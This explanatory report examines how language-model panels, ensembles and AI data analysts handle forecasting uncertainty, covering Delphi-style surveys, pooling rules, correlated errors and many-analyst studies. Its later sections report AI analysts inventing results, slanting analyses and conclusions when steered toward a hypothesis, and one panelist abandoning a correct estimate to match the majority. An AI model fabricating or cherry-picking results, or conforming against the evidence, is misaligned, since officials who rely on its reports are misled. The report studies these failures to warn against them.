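In the ransomware survey, personas disagreed much less after the mediator's summary, but the two base models disagreed almost as much as before. Different personas on the same base model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round and 0.5 in the second. The same persona on different base models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 in the second. By the end, the difference between base models was almost nine times the difference between personas.

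Human panels can differ far more. In an earlier study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked two groups of experts how likely an attacker with AI help would be to succeed at developing malware. The two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated that survey, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human group by 5.0 points and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. GPT-5.1's close match only modestly supports its estimates, because the second human group consistently gave lower ones.

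The researchers also replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, which changed the panel's estimates by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. An agency might commission a second simulated panel with new personas to check the first and take similar answers as confirmation, even though it would mostly be querying the same model again.

The two base models disagreed most about quantities. The table gives the median final estimates for an AI model able to solve the hardest benchmark task in the survey:

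| Quantity | Baseline without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, a 19-fold difference. The panels' explanations do not account for this difference. Both panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but Opus 4.1 set those limits much higher.

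Lorenz and Fritz see a parallel in a 2024 study by James Bisbee and colleagues, in which language models imitating survey respondents matched real people's average answers but gave answers that varied too little. For example, if half of a population rates a politician 20 out of 100 and the other half 80, simulated respondents who all answer about 50 match the average but don't show the division.

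### The ice-sheet survey

Experts' ranges do not have to narrow. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 22 specialists at two workshops in 2018. They estimated snowfall, surface runoff and the flow of ice into the sea for the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets at four dates between 2050 and 2300. They did this for two scenarios, with warming reaching either 2°C or 5°C by 2100, and gave a median and a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value.

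The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered them privately. They also answered test questions with known values, and their scores determined each expert's weight in the final result. On the second day they saw the combined estimates and could revise their own, but few did. Some disagreements remained unresolved, including one about what had caused West Antarctica's recent ice loss. Seven experts mainly blamed natural variability, seven put more weight on external causes, and eight weighted the two equally.

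Under high warming, the survey's median for the ice sheets' total contribution to sea level by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. Uncertainty had grown since a similar survey six years earlier. Bamber and colleagues think this was probably because researchers had learned more about how complicated the ice sheets are. Under a procedure that rewarded agreement, this growth in uncertainty would have counted as a failure.

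Lorenz and Fritz gave the same questions to their panels. For 2050 under high warming, both models had a median of about 65 mm, against 120 mm for the human experts. Part of this gap may come from how the figures count the ice loss already under way in 2000–2010. The published human median of 12 cm includes that loss, which adds 0.76 mm a year, or 38 mm by 2050. Lorenz and Fritz describe their figures as measured above that baseline. If their human figure includes it, adding 38 mm to the models' median would give a like-for-like comparison of about 103 mm against 120 mm.

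The baseline would explain much less of the differences for 2300. GPT-5.1's median under high warming was still about half the human median, whereas Opus 4.1's had closed the gap. The two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

Both models gave wider ranges for later dates and for more warming, as the human experts did. SaferAI's simulated experts did not show this pattern. However, Bamber and colleagues published their survey before the models' training data ended, so the models may have learned the pattern from the survey.

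The researchers then added newer observations to GPT-5.1's briefing. Over a few years after 2018, each ice sheet had added only 0.1 or 0.2 mm to sea level beyond the baseline trend, and the margins of error were larger than these amounts. The panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 mm and the top of the range fell by 13%.

Some fall is reasonable, since the forecasts assume that ice loss will speed up and the observations showed almost no sign of it. But the test measures sensitivity to evidence, and a method can pass it and still overreact. The test does not show whether a few years of data should lower a forecast for 2300 by 24 cm, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that they should.

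### A ransom question with two meanings

On one ransomware question, the model panels' estimates seemed to imply that AI would make ransoms smaller. In SaferAI's worksheet, victims pay in 30% of successful attacks, and the average payment is $550,000. The panelists had to estimate the average ransom if attackers had AI. This could mean the average among victims who pay, which starts at $550,000, or the average over all successful attacks, which starts at 30% of that, or $165,000.

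The human experts used the first meaning, while four of the five panelists on each model used the second. For the least capable AI in the survey, the first-round medians were $180,000 for GPT-5.1 and $175,000 for Opus 4.1, compared with $550,000 for the humans.

The one Opus 4.1 panelist who read the question as intended estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, the panelist cut it to $275,000, a figure that fits neither reading of the question, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its original answer and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

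After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, all ten panelists started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Opus 4.1's estimates rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level, which reflects a real disagreement about what AI could do.

Being able to rerun the survey is a practical advantage over human panels. Bamber and colleagues had to discard the answers of two experts who misunderstood part of their survey, in one case because there was no time to go back and correct them. But the panelists' explanations were not enough to find the problem. Opus 4.1's explanation referred only to things like "modest increases", and its starting figure appeared only in the reasoning it produced before answering. An agency without access to that reasoning could have mistaken the effect of a badly worded question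 for uncertainty about ransoms.

In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) argued that most Delphi questions can be read in many ways. He gives the example of asking when "mass information utilities" will become common. Two people who agree about every fact could still give different answers. Someone who thinks of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, and someone who thinks of home computer services throughout the industrialized world could answer the twenty-first.

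### Learning or conformity

A narrower range is an improvement if panelists converge because they have learned from one another, but it loses information if they converge to fit in. Sackman believed that Delphi mostly produced conformity, because showing panelists the median in effect tells them the "correct" answer. He compared it to a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room watched a fixed point of light that seemed to drift. They gave different estimates of how far it moved when they were alone, but agreed closely after a few rounds of hearing one another's estimates.

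He also cites a 1938 study in which people guessed how many members the US Communist Party would have the following year. The middle half of the guesses ran from 100,000 to 1 million. After the same people received membership figures that were five times too high, the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. In a second group, which received the correct figures, it ran from 33,000 to 38,000. The misinformed group agreed about as closely, proportionally, as the informed one, which shows that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. This was not a Delphi study, however, and the participants were sensible to rely on what looked like real statistics.

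Dalkey's experiments suggest that a group's estimate can improve even when nobody learns anything about the subject. Students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. If the true value is 10 and three people answer 12, 30 and 36, their average is 26. The first person has good reasons and keeps the answer of 12, while the other two are guessing and change theirs to 26. The new average is about 21, which is closer to the truth because only the guessers moved. Dalkey found that this effect explained only part of the improvement, and that panelists also had a weak tendency to move toward the truth.

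This mechanism works only if the panelists who keep their answers know more than those who change them. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright warn that a panelist's confidence may reflect status instead of expertise, and that pressure to agree remains even when answers are anonymous.

Five personas on one base model share the same training and read the same evidence, so they can learn less from one another than five human experts can. Discussion could still correct a misreading or an arithmetic mistake. On the ransom question, however, discussion led the only Opus 4.1 panelist who had read the question as intended to defer to the majority.

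The remaining gap between the base models also suggests conformity. Each panel discussed only its own answers, so GPT-5.1's panelists never saw Opus 4.1's estimates. If discussion had moved both panels toward the truth, they should also have moved toward each other. But the gap between them shrank only from 4.8 to 4.4 points, while the differences within each panel nearly vanished.

Human experts also converged, but less completely. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread within a panel, the human experts in the ransomware survey went from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, a fall of a quarter. Opus 4.1 fell by about three-fifths, from 0.49 to 0.19. GPT-5.1 started at 0.10 and ended at 0.08, so it had little room to converge. The panelists' explanations do not reliably reflect these changes. About half of the two models' explanations mentioned the panel's average or the feedback, compared with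 fewer than 1% of the human experts' explanations, although the humans also moved toward the average.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) concluded that researchers should study how individual panelists change their judgments. Such experiments are easy to run with model panels. A researcher could give the same panel an accurate summary of its answers in one run and an invented summary in another. Panelists who followed both summaries equally would be conforming.

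### Which disagreement to report

Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Dalkey's results support using the first-round spread, since feedback reduced his students' disagreement faster than their errors. The 19-fold difference over ransomware attempts supports comparing base models, since a reader could not have inferred from either panel's final range that another model, given the same evidence, would reach such a different answer.

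Both signals can also fail. The first-round spread among GPT-5.1's panelists was about a seventh of the human experts'. The two base models both put sea level in 2050 at about 65 mm, while the human experts' median was 120 mm. Even if the baseline accounts for much of that gap, models trained on similar text can share an error that comparing them would not reveal.

Cautious wording in an explanation cannot replace a range of estimates. In the ransomware survey, about 95% of GPT-5.1's explanations contained a substantive expression of uncertainty, compared with 66% of the human experts' and 31% of Opus 4.1's. Yet Opus 4.1, which expressed uncertainty least often of the three, gave the estimates furthest from everyone else's on the number of criminal groups. An agency that commissions a simulated panel would learn more by asking for every first-round estimate from several base models, before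 a mediator summarizes them.

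## Combining forecasts from several models

An agency that asks several models for a probability usually wants a single number. The simplest way to get one is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities (the ordinary mean if the weights are equal). Pooling often makes forecasts more accurate, but it discards the differences between them. The choice of average can also reverse a decision, as the flood-barrier example showed.

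### What an average hides

Two models that put the chance of a flood at 10% and 90% have the same average as two models that both say 50%.

Entropy, the measure that Yang and colleagues applied to betting prices, can show the difference. With linear pooling, the entropy of the pooled forecast splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the forecasts + disagreement

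| Forecasts | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10%, 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1%, 4%, 25% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The average entropy can be read as first-order uncertainty, and the disagreement between models as second-order uncertainty, only if the models' probabilities are well grounded. A model that outputs 50% because it has no relevant information adds as much to the average entropy as a model that outputs 50% based on solid evidence.

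The last row contains the three guesses about the ship fire. They differ by a factor of 25, but the disagreement is only 0.09 bits because all three probabilities are fairly low. The ministry's sprinklers paid for themselves if the probability of a fire was above 5%, and the guesses fall on both sides of that threshold. The right decision can therefore depend on which guess is used, even when the disagreement in bits is small.

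### From twelve models to fifteen

An early test of pooling, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), asked twelve models for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. The tournament was still running, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The median of their forecasts was about as accurate as the pooled forecast of 925 people. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a modest one. In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the human median, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

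*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, July 2026) used fifteen models, 254 questions and a wider choice of pooling rules. The models ranged from small ones that run on a local computer, such as Mistral 7B, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events, and each had at least 75 traders. Douven asked the models for the probability that a statement was true and told them not to search the internet.

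Douven compared six rules for pooling the fifteen forecasts. Four were fixed formulas: the arithmetic mean, the median, the harmonic mean and the geometric mean of the odds. The other two, a logistic regression and a small neural network, were trained on 160 earlier questions to combine the forecasts. Douven tested all six on 94 later questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

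| Method | Brier score on the 94 later questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The harmonic mean and the geometric mean of the odds did worse than the median. Both learned rules beat every individual model, which Douven counts as evidence that combining models can produce a wisdom-of-crowds effect. But only the logistic regression beat a constant forecast of 50%, and only slightly. The regression was closer to the truth than the arithmetic mean on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its better average came from large gains on a few questions.

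The learned weights had little relation to the models' accuracy. The logistic regression tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the other models' errors, and it gave nine of the fifteen a negative weight, so that a higher forecast from one of those nine lowered the pooled figure. Douven also found a formula that used only the difference between the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored 0.243. Its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%, so some of its success may come from hedging. A pooled figure of this kind can be accurate, but it doesn't summarize the models' estimates, and an official would struggle to explain it.

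### Answers in the training data

A model can recall an event's outcome instead of forecasting it if the outcome was in its training data. Douven's 94 test questions all resolved after 1 September 2025, later than the training cutoffs of all fifteen models. On the initial set of 208 questions, which included many older ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of those that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved after it.

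This contamination distorted comparisons between models. On the initial set, the average forecast of the five small local models had a 36% higher (worse) Brier score than that of the ten large cloud models. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, although 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking.

Contamination can also make agreement between models look more trustworthy than it is. If several models learned the outcome of an old question from their training data, they will agree and be right. An analyst who tests an ensemble on such questions may conclude that agreement is a good sign of accuracy. But the models can't have learned the outcomes of events that haven't happened yet, so their agreement about those events may be less reliable than the test suggests.

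The human traders did much better than the models. On the initial set, market prices from August 2025 had a Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the models' average, even though some models may have known some of the answers. Douven sees no conflict with the 2024 study, in which the human forecasts did not come from a market. Manifold's traders bet repeatedly and react to one another and to the news.

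### Why fifteen models may be worth little more than one

Averaging improves accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If n models each have an error with variance s², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the models' errors are independent, their correlation r is zero, and averaging fifteen models cuts the variance to a fifteenth of a single model's. If r is 0.8, the variance falls only to 12.2/15, or 81%, which is the same reduction that about 1.2 independent models (15/12.2) would give. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that adding more models can never raise the number of independent equivalents above 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

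Measured correlations between models' errors are often high. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from Metaculus and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

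Not all of the correlation between the models' errors reflects shared mistakes. Two people who know that a coin is fair will both say 50% before every toss, and their errors will be identical even though neither has made a mistake. But all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove an error that they all make in the same direction.

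The same problem appears when models classify rather than forecast. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

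When models' errors are correlated, the spread of their forecasts understates how far the average is likely to be from the truth. Suppose fifteen models have typical errors of 10 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Most of each model's error is shared by all of them, so comparing the models does not reveal it. Their forecasts will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, but their average will typically be about 9 points from the truth. An analyst who treats the models as independent will divide 4.5 by the square root of 15 and report a margin of 1.2 points, which is almost eight times too small.

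The range between the lowest and highest forecasts in an ensemble is a questionable credal set because it reflects only the probabilities that a few similar models happened to give. It may leave out a view that rarely appeared in their training data.

### What disagreement between models measures

Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, but disagreement can still be a useful warning. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) at MIT and other institutions use it to find answers that a model gives confidently but wrongly. Their method works on text, so it does not need access to a model's internal probabilities:

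1. Ask one model the same question several times and measure how similar its answers are in meaning.
2. Ask other models the same question and measure how similar their answers are to the first model's.
3. Subtract the second similarity from the first to get the disagreement between models.

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another, its self-inconsistency is 0.05. If their average similarity to other models' answers is only 0.40, the disagreement between models is 0.95 minus 0.40, or 0.55. The total uncertainty is the sum, 0.60, but querying the first model repeatedly would have revealed only 0.05 of it.

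Across ten tasks and five small open models, total uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better on average than self-inconsistency. On a set of short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, the researchers tried more complicated ways to choose the comparison models, but using models from different companies worked best.

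The method was most useful on tasks where the models usually gave the same correct answers, so that a disagreement stood out. It helped less on tasks with several good answers, such as summarizing a document, because models can then differ without any being wrong. Requests for policy recommendations often have several good answers too. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data may disagree too little.

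Two financial studies found that disagreement can reflect something other than doubt about a forecast. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) analyzed 928 forecasts of quarterly returns from an investment platform run by Ramdowar's company. Each forecast averaged the predictions of seven "advisors", all of them Gemini models with different instructions. Disagreement among the advisors appeared to be a good warning of error, since the average error was 10.3 percentage points for the 25% of forecasts with the least disagreement and 21.1 points for the 25% with the most.

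However, a rule that always predicted no change in price had almost the same pattern of errors, rising from 9.9 to 21.2 points. The advisors disagreed more about assets with volatile prices, which are harder for anyone to forecast. An analyst could have measured that volatility from past prices, and the disagreement did not clearly show when the advisors' own judgment was worth following. The spread between models mostly reflected first-order uncertainty.

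In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models scored the transcripts of companies' calls with investors. Disagreement between the models did not predict later disagreement or larger errors among human analysts, or unusual trading. If the models had disagreed because a call was ambiguous, analysts should have disagreed about it too, so much of the models' disagreement may have come from quirks of the individual models.

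An agency has to find out why its models differ, because the total amount of disagreement does not show the cause. One model may have found a relevant report that the others missed, or it may have misread the question, as the panelists did with SaferAI's ransom question.

### Choosing and weighting the models

If models make similar mistakes, adding one that makes different mistakes may help more than adding another good one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, using 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament to find how best to allocate five forecasts among five models. The best allocation was two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

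Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most. On a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best combination without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two gave such similar forecasts. The researchers did not calculate margins of error, so the order of the models is more reliable than the size of these differences.

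Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and tested every pair in which both models were worse than the group's best. They learned the weights for combining forecasts from half of the questions. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model.

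That result is better evidence of what is possible than of what an analyst should expect. Only 28% of the 1,121 pairs succeeded with learned weights, and only 6% with a simple mean. The researchers also identified the successful pairs after seeing the test results. The number of successful groups rose from 11 with two models to 12 with three, then returned to 11 with four or five.

Another approach, Cooke weighting, weights experts by how well they answer test questions, as the ice-sheet survey did. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted it for language models. They give each model a set of "seed" questions and make its weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the correct answers.

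This rule sharply reduces the weight of a model that makes confident mistakes. Suppose model A assigns 80% to the correct answer on each of two seed questions, while model B assigns 99% on one and 1% on the other. A's score is 0.8 and B's is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.1, so A gets 89% of the weight.

Zheng and Zhang used exam questions and calculated separate weights for each subject. For three strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the weights made little difference on the easier exam. For a mixed panel of seven models, Cooke weighting raised accuracy on that exam from 92.1% with equal weights to 94.3%, slightly above the best single model's 93.5%. On a harder exam, its accuracy was 87.8%, just below the best single model's 88.0%, but wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 3.3% of all answers to 1.8%.

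Like the corrections for narrow ranges, the method works only if the test questions resemble the real one. It also scores each model separately and ignores correlations between them. If an agency added a near-copy of a good model to its panel, the copy would get the same high weight but contribute almost no new information.

Sometimes pooling does not help. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models rank 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise, while fundraising was still under way. The ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result. Ensembles of the top three models, of all the models, and of models and people together all did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The one notable exception combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini and reached 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant.

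To rely on the best single model, an agency would have to know in advance which one it was. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects, the new ranking of the models correlated only moderately with the first, at about 0.54. Choosing the model that did best before is reasonable when it is clearly ahead, but gives no protection if that model is wrong about the question at hand.

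### Varying the prompt and the persona

An analyst can also vary the question, using a proposed method called "opinion fuzzing". The analyst would ask several models the same question in many wordings and under several personas, then study the pattern of the answers before averaging them. With 20 wordings, five models and four personas, a question about the ship fire would produce 400 answers, usually for a few dollars.

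Because the design covers every combination, the analyst can work out how much each factor changes the answer. Suppose the average answer is 8% when the prompt asks for "the risk of a fire" and 14% when it asks whether the ship "could catch fire". An analyst who used only one prompt would miss this six-point difference, which matters especially if the break-even probability is 10%, because the two averages fall on either side of it. The difference is due to the wording and is not evidence about the batteries.

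Personas may add little variety, since they mattered less than the base model in Lorenz and Fritz's study. If the errors in the 400 answers had an average correlation of 0.5, the answers together would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

This kind of variation measures how stable an answer is. Instability is a good reason to distrust any single response, but the models can agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all rely on the same outdated fire tests. The lowest and highest of the 400 answers are not lower and upper probabilities, because an analyst could widen that range by adding stranger prompts, without learning anything new about the ship.

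### Publishing the forecasts beside the average

Pooling has a mathematical guarantee in its favor. Aitchison and colleagues cite an identity for equally weighted forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose two models forecast a 10% and a 90% chance of a flood, and the flood happens. Their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. The squared error of the pooled forecast, 50%, is that average minus the variance of the forecasts, or 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25. Variance is never negative, so an agency that can't tell which model is best does at least as well with the pooled forecast as it would, on average, by picking a model at random. The pooled forecast can still do much worse than the best model, as it does here.

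Combining forecasts may help more when they come from different kinds of sources. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of models' errors and the size of prediction markets' errors. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a combination that gave about one-third of the weight to the models and the rest to market prices beat either alone on one set of questions. On another set, adding market prices did not improve the AI system's forecasts.

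An agency can get all of these gains and still publish the individual forecasts beside the pooled figure, along with the prompts and each model's name and version. If the three estimates in the flood-barrier decision had come from models, a council that saw them beside the pooled 12% could ask whether the 30% estimate drew on information that the other two did not use.

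## Five thousand AI analyses of three datasets

A language model that analyzes data has to make many choices, such as which records to drop, which factors to adjust for and which statistical method to use. Several options are usually defensible, and they can lead to different answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured these differences by having language models carry out 4,946 analyses of three datasets. The idea came from studies in which many human teams analyze the same data.

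### Human teams with the same data

In 2018, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* gave 29 teams the same soccer records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and 2 means dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant difference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, no team found a significant bias in the other direction.

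Results varied more in a study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data, and the estimated effects ranged from large and negative to large and positive. The researchers recorded the teams' choices in detail, but 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng point out in *ForkSCOPE* (2026).

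Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data included six measures of support for social policies, in areas such as pensions, housing and health care. A team that studied pensions and one that studied housing could therefore get different results without disagreeing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had deliberately recreated a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Officials who commission an analysis are often in the same position.

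### Four models and five personas

Bertran and colleagues removed this source of disagreement by telling every AI analyst which quantity to estimate:

| Data | Hypothesis | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer records from the 2018 study | Referees give dark-skinned players more red cards | Difference in the probability of a red card |
| An experiment with programmers | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of completion times with and without AI |
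| US election surveys | People who watch more TV news hold policy views that better fit their stated ideology | Strength of the link between TV news and mismatched views |

The analysts ran on four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each analyst worked alone for up to an hour, writing and running its own code. It then reported an estimate with a 95% confidence interval and said whether the data supported the hypothesis.

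The researchers also gave each analyst one of five personas. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was already convinced that it was true. They told analysts with the other two personas to try many methods and present the strongest defensible case for the hypothesis. For the more extreme of the two, they called this the analyst's "primary objective" and told it not to mention in its report that the exercise was a stress test.

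In trial runs, some analysts invented results or repeated published findings from memory. The researchers therefore had a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full record of each analysis, including the code. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the skeptical, neutral and convinced personas, and more than half of those with instructions to seek support. Sonnet 4.5's own runs had the lowest rejection rate of the four models, at 18%, but the auditor may have favored work like its own.

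### How far the results spread

Estimates from the election surveys ranged from negative to positive, even among the runs that passed the audit. The analysts differed in how many factors they adjusted for, which type of regression they used, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined survey years. In the programming experiment, they differed in how they handled recorded times of zero and variation between developers. In the soccer data, they differed in how they modeled rare events such as red cards and whether they allowed for similarities between related records.

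The persona had a large effect on the conclusions. In the election surveys, the share of analysts who found the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the most extreme support-seeking persona than with the skeptical one. In the programming experiment, it was 66 points higher. Much of this gap came from the instruction to look for support. Results differed only modestly between the skeptical and convinced personas, which had opposite expectations but no such instruction. The audit narrowed the gap between the extremes but did not close it.

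The spread also depends on how much the instructions leave open. When Bertran and colleagues gave the AI analysts the written method of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, most of the estimates were close to that team's result. An agency could reduce disagreement the same way, but agreement among analysts who follow one method does not show that the method was a good choice.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

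Every one of these reports included a confidence interval, and a reader could easily take it to cover all of the uncertainty. An invented example shows why it does not. A city wants to know whether a job-training program raises earnings. The program costs 50 euros a month per participant, so it pays for itself only if monthly earnings rise by more than that. Four analysts use the same records:

| Method | Estimated rise, euros a month | 95% confidence interval |
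|---|---|---|
| Compare participants with other job seekers | 110 | 70 to 150 |
| Also adjust for age and education | 70 | 30 to 110 |
| Also adjust for earlier earnings | 40 | 0 to 80 |
| Also count people who dropped out | 0 | −40 to 40 |

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, which is how much an estimate might vary if the city drew a different sample of people and analyzed it by the same method. The interval at the top of the table is entirely above 50 euros and the one at the bottom is entirely below, so one report would be clearly favorable to the program and the other clearly unfavorable. A city that received only one report would not know that the result depended on the method.

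More data would not solve this. With 100 times as many people, each interval would extend only 4 euros on either side of its estimate, but the four estimates could be just as far apart.

If the city gave the four methods equal weight, it could add the sampling variance of about 400 to the variance between methods of about 1,600, for a total of about 2,000. A 95% interval around the average estimate of 55 euros would run from about −35 to 145 euros, more than twice as wide as any interval in the table.

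Real analyses can show a similar pattern. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) collected 4,392 AI analyses of the immigration data, all of which had passed an automated review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval.

### Beliefs and instructions

Bertran and colleagues explicitly told their most extreme persona to find support, an instruction few officials would give. Miao and colleagues tested a subtler influence by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short statement of belief, for or against immigration, and asking for a rigorous analysis. Each AI analyst fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views.

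The gap was almost zero in the first round. It grew as the analysts looked at their results and decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. A smaller gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports across this and three other questions. Human experts read a sample of 40 reports, and for 31 of them, most of the experts found no serious error. Someone who reads only the final report would therefore be unlikely to detect the persona's influence.

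Newer AI models gave a different result on the same immigration data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, running each 20 times under each set of instructions. An anti-immigration belief in the prompt barely changed the average estimates. The two results may differ partly because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from every statistical model an analyst fitted, while Miao and colleagues compared only those that analysts chose to report.

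Alizadeh and colleagues then told the analysts to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The estimates again changed little, but Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code also became less likely to apply a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant. It quoted such a rule in 10 of its 20 conclusions under the normal instructions and in 2 under the new ones. An agency could guard against this by requiring a written rule before the analysis starts and then checking the conclusion against it.

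Some newer models do flag a conflict between methods when given both results. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gave Claude models pairs of valid analyses from drug studies. When the analyses disagreed and the instructions favored neither, Claude Opus 5 referred 198 of 200 cases to a human, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 referred 35 of 200. Under pressure from the study's sponsor, the order reversed and the smallest model referred the most cases. An agency would have to retest this behavior whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

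### What a distribution of results can show

An obvious remedy is to run the analysis many times and publish all of the results. Cui and Alexander (2026) recommend this in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, and also advise using models from at least two companies. They asked six models to analyze reappointments to government posts in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Across 480 attempts, even runs with identical settings gave different estimates, some positive and some negative. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. Many differences began in data preparation, such as the handling of missing values.

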